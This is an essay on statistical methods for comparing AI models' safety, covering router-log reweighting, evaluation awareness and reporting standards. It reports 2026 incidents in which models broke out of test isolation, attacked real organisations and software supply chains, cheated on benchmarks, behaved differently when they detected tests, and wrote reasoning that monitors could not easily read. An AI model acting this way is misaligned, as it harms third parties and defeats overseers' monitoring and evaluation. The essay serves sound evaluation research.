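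The usual objection to estimating effects for subgroups is that small trials cannot do it. On the core task that most people completed, Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of access depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or experience with language models. But the average effect on that task has a standard error of about 8 percentage points (pp). If the participants are split in half, the difference in effect between the halves has a standard error of about 16 pp, so it would have to exceed 30 pp to be significant. Testing many subgroups also raises the risk of a false positive. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 51%, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

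The reply is right about the statistics, but it gives no reason to think that skilled users gain as little as novices. The laboratory trial excluded experienced biologists, so no reanalysis of its data can estimate the effect on them. The objection assumes that skilled people gain more from access, and the evidence on that is mixed. Skilled people may account for much of the total danger but gain little from a model, because they could succeed without it. The total effect also depends on the size of each group. A gain of 30 percentage points for 100 skilled people means 30 more successes, while a gain of 1 percentage point for 10,000 novices means 100 more, though a skilled attacker may do far more damage each time.

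*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) forgoes statistical tests because data are scarce. It recommends that uplift studies describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such a description can show at which step a skilled person saves time, but not how often that leads to success.

Deliberately recruiting skilled people is a better solution where feasible. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 included 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild benefit that was not statistically significant. Fifty experts are still few if each attempts a task once, but measuring each person repeatedly helps. In the first persuasion experiment, the debaters held about 18 conversations each, and the researchers could estimate an effect for every human persuader. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. Misuse trials could likewise give each expert many short tasks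 and provide a model for a random half, provided that what the expert learns from the model on one task does not help with the next.

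## Comparing models from deployment records and incidents

Researchers who run a trial recruit the participants and choose the tasks, so they have to argue that the result applies to real users. Deployment records already contain the requests that customers send, in the products they use. But comparing models from these records is difficult because users, routers and release dates determine which model answers each request, and these factors can be related to how dangerous the request is.

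### Reweighting a router's log

In the router example from Frauen and colleagues, the larger model gets the harder queries. Suppose that "hard" queries are those close to a forbidden topic, and that both models are more likely to answer these queries harmfully. An invented log of 10,000 queries might look like this.

| Requests | Sent to larger model | Harmful responses | Sent to smaller model | Harmful responses |
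|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (8,000) | 800 | 8 (1%) | 7,200 | 144 (2%) |
| Hard (2,000) | 1,800 | 180 (10%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| All (10,000) | 2,600 | 188 (7.2%) | 7,400 | 174 (2.4%) |

The larger model appears 4.9 pp more harmful, although it does better on both kinds of request. The useful quantity is E[Y(a)], the rate of harm if every request had gone to model a. An analyst can estimate it by dividing each outcome by the probability that the router would choose that model in that context:

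E[Y(a)] ≈ (1/N) Σ Yᵢ / p(a | xᵢ).

The sum runs over the requests that model a answered, xᵢ is the recorded context of request i, and N is the number of requests in the whole log. The larger model received a tenth of the ordinary requests, so its 8 harmful responses to them count as 80. It received nine tenths of the hard requests, so its 180 harmful responses to those count as 200. The total is 280 harmful responses in 10,000 requests, or 2.8%. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 144/0.9 + 30/0.1 = 460, or 4.6%. Using the larger model for every request would therefore lower the rate of harmful responses by 1.8 percentage points compared with using the smaller one.

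The estimate is less precise than you would expect from the size of the log, because about two-thirds of the variance comes from the 200 hard requests that the smaller model answered, which are 2% of the log. The 95% interval runs from about −3.0 to −0.6 pp, whereas an experiment that split the same requests evenly at random between the two models would give about −2.5 to −1.1 pp.

The problem is worse for agents that choose a model at every step. If each choice has a probability of one half, a particular sequence of ten choices has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Later choices may also depend on what the earlier models did. Frauen and colleagues regard evaluating such sequences as an open challenge.

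### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting removes confounding only if the recorded context captures everything that influenced both the choice of model and the outcome. Frauen and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough. For example, the router might use a record of past abuse that is missing from the log. If it sent the users with the worst records to the larger model, the adjusted figures would still understate that model's advantage.

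An analyst can at least calculate how large a hidden bias would have to be to explain the whole effect. If the other three rates in the table are right, the smaller model's true rate on hard requests would have to be 6% instead of 15% for the 1.8 percentage point effect to vanish. Someone who knows how the router works can judge whether an error that large is plausible.

The second condition is overlap: each model must sometimes have answered in each context. If the smaller model had never received a hard request, its rate of harm on those requests could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall rate could be anything from 1.6% to 21.6%. The effect of using the larger model would then lie between −18.8 and +1.2 pp. Reweighting cannot narrow this range because the smaller model's records contain no hard requests to reweight. The analyst can restrict the claim to ordinary requests, or the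 company can send a small random share of hard requests to the smaller model.

Overlap also fails when a developer switches all its users to a new model on one day, because no week's traffic then contains both models. A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt. The paper reports how often several OpenAI models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from that model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation.

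Reweighting also doesn't correct the labels. If a judge missed half of the larger model's harmful responses because of their reassuring style, that model's true rate would be 5.6%, higher than the smaller model's 4.6%, but its adjusted rate would still be 2.8%. Missing labels can also distort the comparison, for example if annotators tend to skip long or difficult responses.

### Incidents at AI developers in 2026

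Incident reports also record what models did outside a planned comparison. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models bypassed their isolation from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations in July. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal research model was mainly responsible.

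Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and none from Google or Meta.

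These counts do not show that Anthropic's agents are seven times as dangerous as OpenAI's, or that Google's and Meta's are harmless, because METR could include only incidents that a company had described in enough detail. A developer that publishes more will therefore have more entries. The catalogue also lacks denominators, such as the number of runs in which each company's agents could have misbehaved. Another 18 cases are those METR found most interesting among a larger number of cheating attempts in its own tests. Companies supplied the remaining two anonymously.

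Even the number of events depends on what counts as one event. Anthropic's breaches can be counted as three incidents or six runs. They also appear twice in the OECD's incident monitor, as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

Incident counts also depend on monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which analysed the incident independently, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. A company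 that searches its records thoroughly may therefore report more incidents than one that does not search.

Anthropic reports six runs out of 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000, but this rate pools all the models in the review. Four of the six runs came from Claude Opus 4.7, one from Claude Mythos 5 and one from an unreleased research model. Without the total number of runs for each model, we can't tell which had the highest rate.

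The models also behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the research model stopped. Each incident involved a different model in a different scenario, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the scenario. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but notes that this was not a controlled comparison. Running all three models in sealed copies of all three scenarios would provide a controlled comparison.

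The settings also differed between developers. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a configuration mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had to overcome a barrier. This difference is important, but it does not show how Anthropic's models would have behaved behind the same barrier. Both companies had also switched off or reduced the safeguards that protect their public products.

The incidents show that these models can cause real harm under some test conditions, and that the containment failed. Anthropic's six runs also set a minimum for how often such behaviour occurred in the runs reviewed. Reassuring patterns need more caution. METR reports that no agent in its catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, but an agent that did so would be less likely to appear there. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

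METR has since urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To compare models, companies would also need to log runs without incidents and record the tools, permissions and monitoring in every run.

### Carrying an effect from tests to deployment

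Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when researchers may carry a causal effect from one population to another, a property they call transportability. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

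Here do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, y is the outcome, z is age, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula combines the trial's results for each age with New York's mix of ages. An evaluator can do the same with kinds of request. In the router example, the larger model would reduce harm by 3 pp on a benchmark where half the requests were hard, but by 1.8 pp with the mix in the log, where 20% are hard.

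This adjustment can be wrong if z is only correlated with the factor that matters. Suppose the researchers had recorded language skills instead of age. If the two cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. An evaluator could make the same mistake by matching a benchmark to deployment on message length, if benchmark authors write long prompts even for easy requests. The recorded data can look the same whether the requests differ in difficulty or only in how they are written, so the evaluator has to know why the two settings differ.

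When z is a mediator, such as whether the model calls a tool, the weights on z must be specific to each model. P\*(z | x), the frequency of tool calls by model x in deployment, replaces P\*(z). This works only if nothing else influences both the choice of model and the tool calls.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw these assumptions as a causal graph, with an extra arrow for each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. If an extra arrow points directly at the outcome, the same treatment and the same z may produce different results in the two populations. Reweighting the trial then does not give the right answer, and researchers need evidence from the target population. A content filter that operates in deployment but not in the test would add such an arrow.

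### Tests built from real traffic

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reduce these differences by building a test from deployment data. They cut off a conversation with an earlier model after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next response. Evaluators can run two models on the same conversations, with a mix of requests drawn from recent use.

The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with ChatGPT traffic after its release. They also checked the method on earlier releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. Where they could compare it with tests made from deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts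 were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's.

The worst forecast concerned a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2. To locate the source of such errors, they made two comparisons:

- They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its actual behaviour there. Any difference comes mainly from the test environment, such as tools that work differently.
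- They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and compared the results with the first set of runs. Any difference comes from the change in conversations.

The largest errors came from differences between the two environments. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Reweighting the requests would not have fixed the worst errors, because the same model responded differently to the same conversations in the two environments.

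Outside researchers can use public conversations instead, but the results are weaker. On WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the method correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two GPT-5 models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

The method covers only the next response, so it misses how users would adapt to the new model. The ChatGPT data exclude business customers, programmers who use the model through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. The method is also likely to miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

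### When the model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose model A responds harmfully to 2% of requests it classifies as tests and 8% of other requests, while model B's rate is always 5%. If model A correctly classifies 95% of test requests, its measured rate is 2.3%, so it looks 2.7 percentage points safer than model B. But if it misclassifies only 5% of deployment requests as tests, its rate in deployment is 7.7%, so it is actually 2.7 percentage points less safe.

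Running both models on identical items does not remove this error, because only model A reacts to being tested. The error would cancel if both models recognised tests equally often and recognising a test changed their rates by the same amount. Reweighting does not help much either, since it would need many test runs that the model mistakes for real use.

Such runs may be scarce. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour. It labelled as evaluations at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests and 5.4% of those from deployment. When it was not asked, mentions of being evaluated appeared in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on alignment tests and 0.018% of deployment conversations. In the tests built from real traffic, all the researchers' measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the deployment figures.

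Other models can also distinguish tests from deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from both and scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models also distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts internally.

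A model may recognise a test without acting on that recognition. Stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour comes from experiments, cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Awareness may make a model look safer, but it may also make the model behave worse if it treats the consequences as unreal. Anthropic's incidents fit this second pattern, since for most of each run the models took real systems for part of an exercise. But Anthropic had no comparison runs in which it told the models that they had internet access.

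Developers have begun to check whether models can tell tests from deployment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in deployment. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. This check is useful but incomplete, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often.

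Tests built from real traffic may not solve the problem of test awareness when comparing models. Williams and colleagues measured awareness when GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. Li and colleagues found that the model that produced a deployment transcript affects how test-like the transcript appears, even after another model has rewritten up to the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test, but no single set of conversations meets that condition for models from two families. An evaluator could instead run both models on conversations from each family's deployment and check whether the difference between the models depends on which family's conversations are used.

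## What published reports claim, and what reporting guidance asks for

In September 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published comparisons of the same two AI models that seemed to disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than Sol. The table shows AISI's result alongside four of OpenAI's.

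| Test and unwanted behaviour | Sol | Astra | Effect of using Astra instead of Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: attack on outside software during a hard cybersecurity task | 6.3% | 29.2% | +22.9 pp |
| OpenAI: attack on a planted service during a hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% | −55.4 pp |
| OpenAI: misaligned outcome in office tasks, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | −15.4 pp |
| OpenAI: the same, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | −5.0 pp |
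| OpenAI: severe flag in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | −0.07 pp |

In both of the first two tests, a model keeps failing at a cybersecurity task and could attack something outside the task instead, but changing the model has opposite effects. The tests differ in their tasks, instructions and simulated surroundings, so these results don't show which difference causes the reversal. Both findings can be correct for their own settings, but calling a model "better aligned" without naming a setting makes a claim about all of the settings.

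### AISI's simulated attacks

Souly and colleagues used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In most of them, the tested model takes over a cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulates the tools, websites and people. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns, without OpenAI's cyber filters. Judge models labelled the runs. The outcome was a completed attack, in which the model delivered harmful code to a software project outside the exercise. The exact rates in the table come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

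Astra and Sol ran on the same scenarios with the same turn limit and safeguards, so the 22.9 pp difference is a reasonable estimate of the effect of swapping these models in this test. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but it ran on fewer scenarios, so its 0% is not directly comparable.

Souly and colleagues wrote the scenarios to elicit this behaviour, so 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would attack in ordinary security work. They also singled out ten scenarios that had most often elicited it from Astra in early testing, which could bias the comparison against Astra. If those ten supply a tenth of each average, the worst case is that Astra attacked in every one of those runs and Sol in none. Astra's rate on the other 90 scenarios would then be (29.2 − 10) ÷ 0.9 = 21.3%, and Sol's would be 6.3 ÷ 0.9 = 7.0%, so the ten scenarios cannot explain the whole difference.

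Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, so that each model had only 100 independent results, the difference would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Some of the 22.9 pp may reflect Astra's skill rather than a greater readiness to attack. Many runs reached the 200-turn limit while the model was stuck at an earlier stage of the attack, and a more capable model gets further in that many turns. Estimating how much damage each model might do requires the total effect, which includes skill, but a study of the models' dispositions should also look at the earlier stages.

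On the ten selected scenarios, Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added a line to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. This comparison shows the effect of the added line on Astra alone. To learn whether Astra is still worse than Sol with the line, an evaluator would have to run Sol with it as well.

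Results also depend on the version of the test. The system card, which OpenAI published 25 days before AISI's report, includes AISI's earlier results for Astra, which attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and it may also have counted a different set of actions. Astra's rate rose by 17 percentage points between the two versions, nearly as much as the gap between Astra and Sol. Comparing a new model's result on the later version with Astra's on the earlier one could therefore be seriously misleading.

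Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main limitation and believe it may have driven some of Astra's attacks. Awareness can make a model behave worse or better. If Astra is more aware than Sol in both kinds of test, that could make Astra look worse in AISI's results and better in OpenAI's.

### Tests built from older models' failures

OpenAI deliberately made many of the tests in the system card difficult. For one set, it chose conversations in which its existing models were not giving ideal responses. For another, it had attacker models write prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. Such tests can show whether OpenAI has fixed known faults, but they favour the newer model when it is compared with older ones.

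Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10 of the same 100 requests, and both fail on 3 of them. A test made from the old model's 10 failures would show a failure rate of 100% for the old model and 30% for the new one, although they are equally safe on the full 100. OpenAI acknowledges that, for this reason, the older models should be expected to refuse the attack prompts less often. For the planted-service test, OpenAI selected the hardest tasks from the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident. AISI's ten scenarios have the opposite bias, because AISI chose scenarios in which Astra had failed.

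In the office tests, the models worked in email, browsers and sales software, where ambiguous instructions made mistakes easy, such as sending a message without permission. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask for the user's approval. The policy lowered the rate of misaligned outcomes by 10.8 pp for Sol but only 0.4 pp for Astra, which narrowed the gap between them from 15.4 pp to 5.0 pp. Users get the policy by default, so the smaller gap better describes the difference they are likely to encounter. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was 0.9 pp above Sol's without the policy and 0.8 pp below it with the policy, although gaps this small may be chance.

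The last row of the table comes from tests built from real traffic. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the same 54,218 internal coding tasks and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol 73, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. OpenAI names its own internal coding traffic as the target distribution and warns against reading the result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. It also reports that one type of flag, for searching for credentials, was more common with Astra.

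Each model had its own system prompt here, so the comparison is between two combinations of model and prompt. A bigger concern is that the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught all of Sol's severe actions but missed 53% of Astra's, the two models would have taken severe actions equally often. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the reasoning, which makes such a large difference in detection less likely. OpenAI could check this by having people label a sample of both models' actions with the reasoning hidden.

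OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks where neither mentioned being tested, and found 57% fewer severe flags. This check conditions on a mediator, because each model's reasoning determines which tasks remain. Still, the difference did not shrink, which is mildly reassuring.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity exercises took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also gives the number of runs, which allows a rough comparison.

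| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Counting runs is better than counting actions, because many of the actions belonged to a single attempt by one agent. A difference as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. The notation Y(m, s) assumes that one run doesn't affect another, so here the setting would have to include the order of the runs.

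The settings also varied. AISI used two simulated networks, and in some runs an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. If Mythos 5 had more of those runs than Sol, the error would confound the comparison. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI notes that it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid using the internet in this way. The count of zero for the other models is weak evidence because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would have a 39% chance of showing no misbehavior in nine runs.

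AISI doesn't use the counts to rank the models, and describes them as a small number of events under very specific conditions. It then ran an experiment, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the record of the most serious run, stopped it just before the harmful step, edited the summary of earlier work that the model receives, and let the model continue with simulated tools. They added evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked that information.

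It apparently did not. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed sample, even though it usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the attack would harm a real person. When the summary also told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples (12%, interval about 3% to 31%). For smaller numbers of additions, the researchers averaged over random selections, much as a conjoint experiment averages over profiles. These are effects of the setting on a model already far into one particular attack.

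Järviniemi and colleagues also ran other models from the same point, but left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. They suspect that awareness of being tested for alignment partly explains why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models. Naming the excluded model and the suspected mediator lets readers see which comparisons the experiment cannot support.

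### When the scoring rule or scaffold decides the result

Capability tests sometimes show the effect of the setting more plainly than safety tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It published three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The longest is more than 23 times the shortest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three.

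The rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats can also change a comparison between models, because models cheat at different rates. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If an evaluator switched from counting these runs as successes to counting them as failures, Sol's score would fall by 12.6 percentage points and Mythos Preview's by 7.8, changing the difference between them by 4.8 points.

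ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in the scaffold that ARC Prize uses for all developers' models, and 99.9% in a scaffold with features that OpenAI designed for managing long contexts. Changing the scaffold raised the score by 37.2 percentage points. Subtracting another model's score in the common scaffold from Astra's 99.9% would attribute that increase to the model rather than the scaffold.

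AISI's December 2026 test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network shows how a report can limit such mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI disclosed that a configuration error had let the models start further inside the network than intended, so readers know that the result applies to attackers who already have some access. It also disclosed that it had disabled the models' safeguards and that no security staff were responding to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two Astra models had the same 100% success rate but differed in cost. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

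Reporting results by difficulty is another simple improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of easy tasks and 30% of medium ones, and Sol on 14% and 15%. Using Astra instead of Sol therefore raised the success rate by 49 percentage points on easy tasks and 15 on medium ones. The pooled effect would be 32 points if half the tasks were easy and about 22 if a fifth were.

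### What guidance asks authors to disclose

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that test results with or without safeguards can mislead if reported alone. The test without safeguards is relevant if someone steals the model or gets round its filters, and the test with them describes what customers receive. AISI compared Astra and Sol only without safeguards. If OpenAI's filters stopped none of Sol's attacks, they would have to stop 78% of Astra's for the two models to be equally dangerous in use. AISI expects the filters to block much of this behaviour, but we won't know which product is more dangerous in use until someone tests both with the filters on.

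NIST's 2026 practices for automated benchmarks ask evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, then disclose how they ran it, quantify the uncertainty and qualify their claims. An evaluator can do all this without stating a target distribution in numbers. STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks for the model version, the safeguards, the methods used to bring out the model's abilities, the number of runs and a human baseline. It also asks for results under alternative test conditions, which comes closest to requiring separate results for each setting.

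The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) applies to developers that choose to sign it. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should run evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They should also give the model tools and scaffolds that match its expected use and the abilities of likely attackers. In effect, developers should test the model in relevant settings, but they do not have to weight those settings.

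Clinical trials have the most explicit rules. Under ICH E9(R1), an international guideline that drug regulators adopted from 2019, researchers should define an estimand by specifying the treatments compared, the population, the outcome measured on each patient, how outcomes are summarized across patients, and how *intercurrent events* are handled. These are events after treatment begins that affect the outcome or its meaning, such as a patient switching to another drug. Cheating by a model is a close parallel, and each of the guideline's five strategies for handling such events would give a different estimand.

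| Strategy in ICH E9(R1) | Application to a run in which the model cheats |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Score the final result as if cheating made no difference |
| Composite | Count cheating as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if cheating had been impossible |
| While on treatment | Score the progress made before the cheating began |
| Principal stratum | Compare the models only on tasks where neither would cheat |

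Deleting the runs with cheating matches none of these, because it leaves each model with a different set of tasks. Refusals, unreadable answers and runs that reach a turn limit also need a rule.

Of these documents, only ICH E9(R1) makes the target population part of the definition of the effect. It doesn't require a separate effect for each subgroup, but the original 1998 guideline, ICH E9, advises researchers who find a benefit in a trial at several hospitals to explore whether the benefit varies between hospitals. Under a similar rule for AI, researchers who report a difference between two models would check whether it varies between scaffolds, prompts and judges. The AI guidance has no such rule, perhaps because it mostly concerns testing a single model.

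### A reporting statement

An author who claims that one model is safer than another could cover the main points of this guidance, and the missing one, with seven items:

1. The contrast: the two models, with their versions, and whether each has its own prompt or scaffold.
2. The outcome and the judge, including the rule for cheating, refusals and unfinished runs.
3. The settings held fixed, such as tools, safeguards and turn limit.
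4. The settings averaged over, their weights, and the target distribution behind the weights.
5. The mediators left free to change with the model.
6. The range of setting-specific effects, with any change of sign.
7. The uncertainty across settings, and which settings the author treats as a sample.

OpenAI summarises its office tests in this sentence: "Across these evaluations, Astra produced fewer unintended outcomes than the comparison models." For the comparison with Sol, a fuller version might read as follows, where the letters stand for details that OpenAI would fill in:

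> With the default confirmation policy, using GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-5.6 Sol at effort level E lowered the rate of misaligned outcomes, as labelled by judge J, by 5.0 pp (from 8.0% to 3.0%). Without the policy, the rate fell by 15.4 pp (from 18.8% to 3.4%). Both models attempted the same n equally weighted office tasks with safeguards S. Each model chose its own actions and decided when to ask for approval. With the policy, the effect ranged from zero for destructive actions to −7.0 pp for unauthorised messages to outsiders. Treating the tasks as a sample of similar tasks gives an interval from L to U for the 5.0 pp reduction. We deliberately made the tasks difficult, so these rates do not estimate how often misaligned outcomes occur in ordinary use.

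The new version is much longer, but most of it could go in a note under the results table. The headline could be "Astra caused 5 pp fewer misaligned outcomes than Sol in difficult office tasks with the default policy". A company that runs a tenth of its agents without the policy could also calculate its own average effect on such tasks as 0.9 × (−5.0) + 0.1 × (−15.4) = −6.0 pp.

The sentence "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" is harder to fix. Item 6 would have to include a range from −55.4 pp in one cybersecurity test to +22.9 pp in another. Averaging those figures with the office test results would make little sense, because the outcomes differ greatly in seriousness. OpenAI summarises AISI's early findings in the card, but a reader of the headline would not expect an effect in the opposite direction. A more accurate sentence would be "Astra did better than Sol in most of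 our tests and worse in AISI's".

### The cost of testing every combination

Testing both models in every combination of settings can become very expensive. In AISI's company network, five features with two options each, such as the starting position, the scaffold and the turn limit, would make 32 settings. A run costs $168 for one Astra model and $429 for the other, so testing both 12 times in every setting would cost about $229,000, compared with about $7,000 in a single setting. Each run of the more expensive model also took almost two days, and engineers would have to build and check every setting.

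Crossing the features multiplies the number of settings, but the number of runs need not grow as much. One run of each model in each of the 32 settings would cost about $19,000, and every run would help estimate both the average effect and how each feature changes it. These estimates would be crude, however. If a typical success rate were 30%, the interaction between the model and one feature would have a standard error of about 23 percentage points, so the study could detect little except a dramatic reversal. The objection therefore still largely holds for long, costly runs.

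It is much weaker for tests with hundreds of runs, such as the 500 per model that Souly and colleagues planned. If evaluators added the line about scope to a random half of each model's runs, they could estimate the difference between Astra and Sol with and without the line, without adding runs. If the rates resembled those observed, each difference would have a standard error of 2 to 3 pp, ignoring similarities between runs of the same scenario. That is precise enough to show whether a gap of 22.9 pp persists under the clearer instructions.

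Evaluators can also test a planned subset of the combinations, which statisticians call a *fractional factorial design*. For example, with three features that have two options each, an evaluator could test four of the eight possible combinations, chosen so that each option appears twice and each pair of options from two features appears once.

| Setting | Tools | Line about scope | Turn limit | Effect of using A instead of B |
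|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | No | Long | +2 pp |
| 2 | On | No | Short | +10 pp |
| 3 | Off | Yes | Short | +2 pp |
| 4 | On | Yes | Long | +2 pp |

The average effect in the four settings tested is +4 pp. Suppose the true effect is +10 pp when the model has tools and no line about scope, and +2 pp otherwise, whatever the turn limit. The average over all eight settings is then also +4 pp, so the evaluator gets the right average from half the work. But in the tested settings, the effect averages +6 pp with a short turn limit and +2 pp with a long one, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the turn limit matters. With this design, the evaluator cannot distinguish an effect of the turn limit from a joint effect of tools and instructions.

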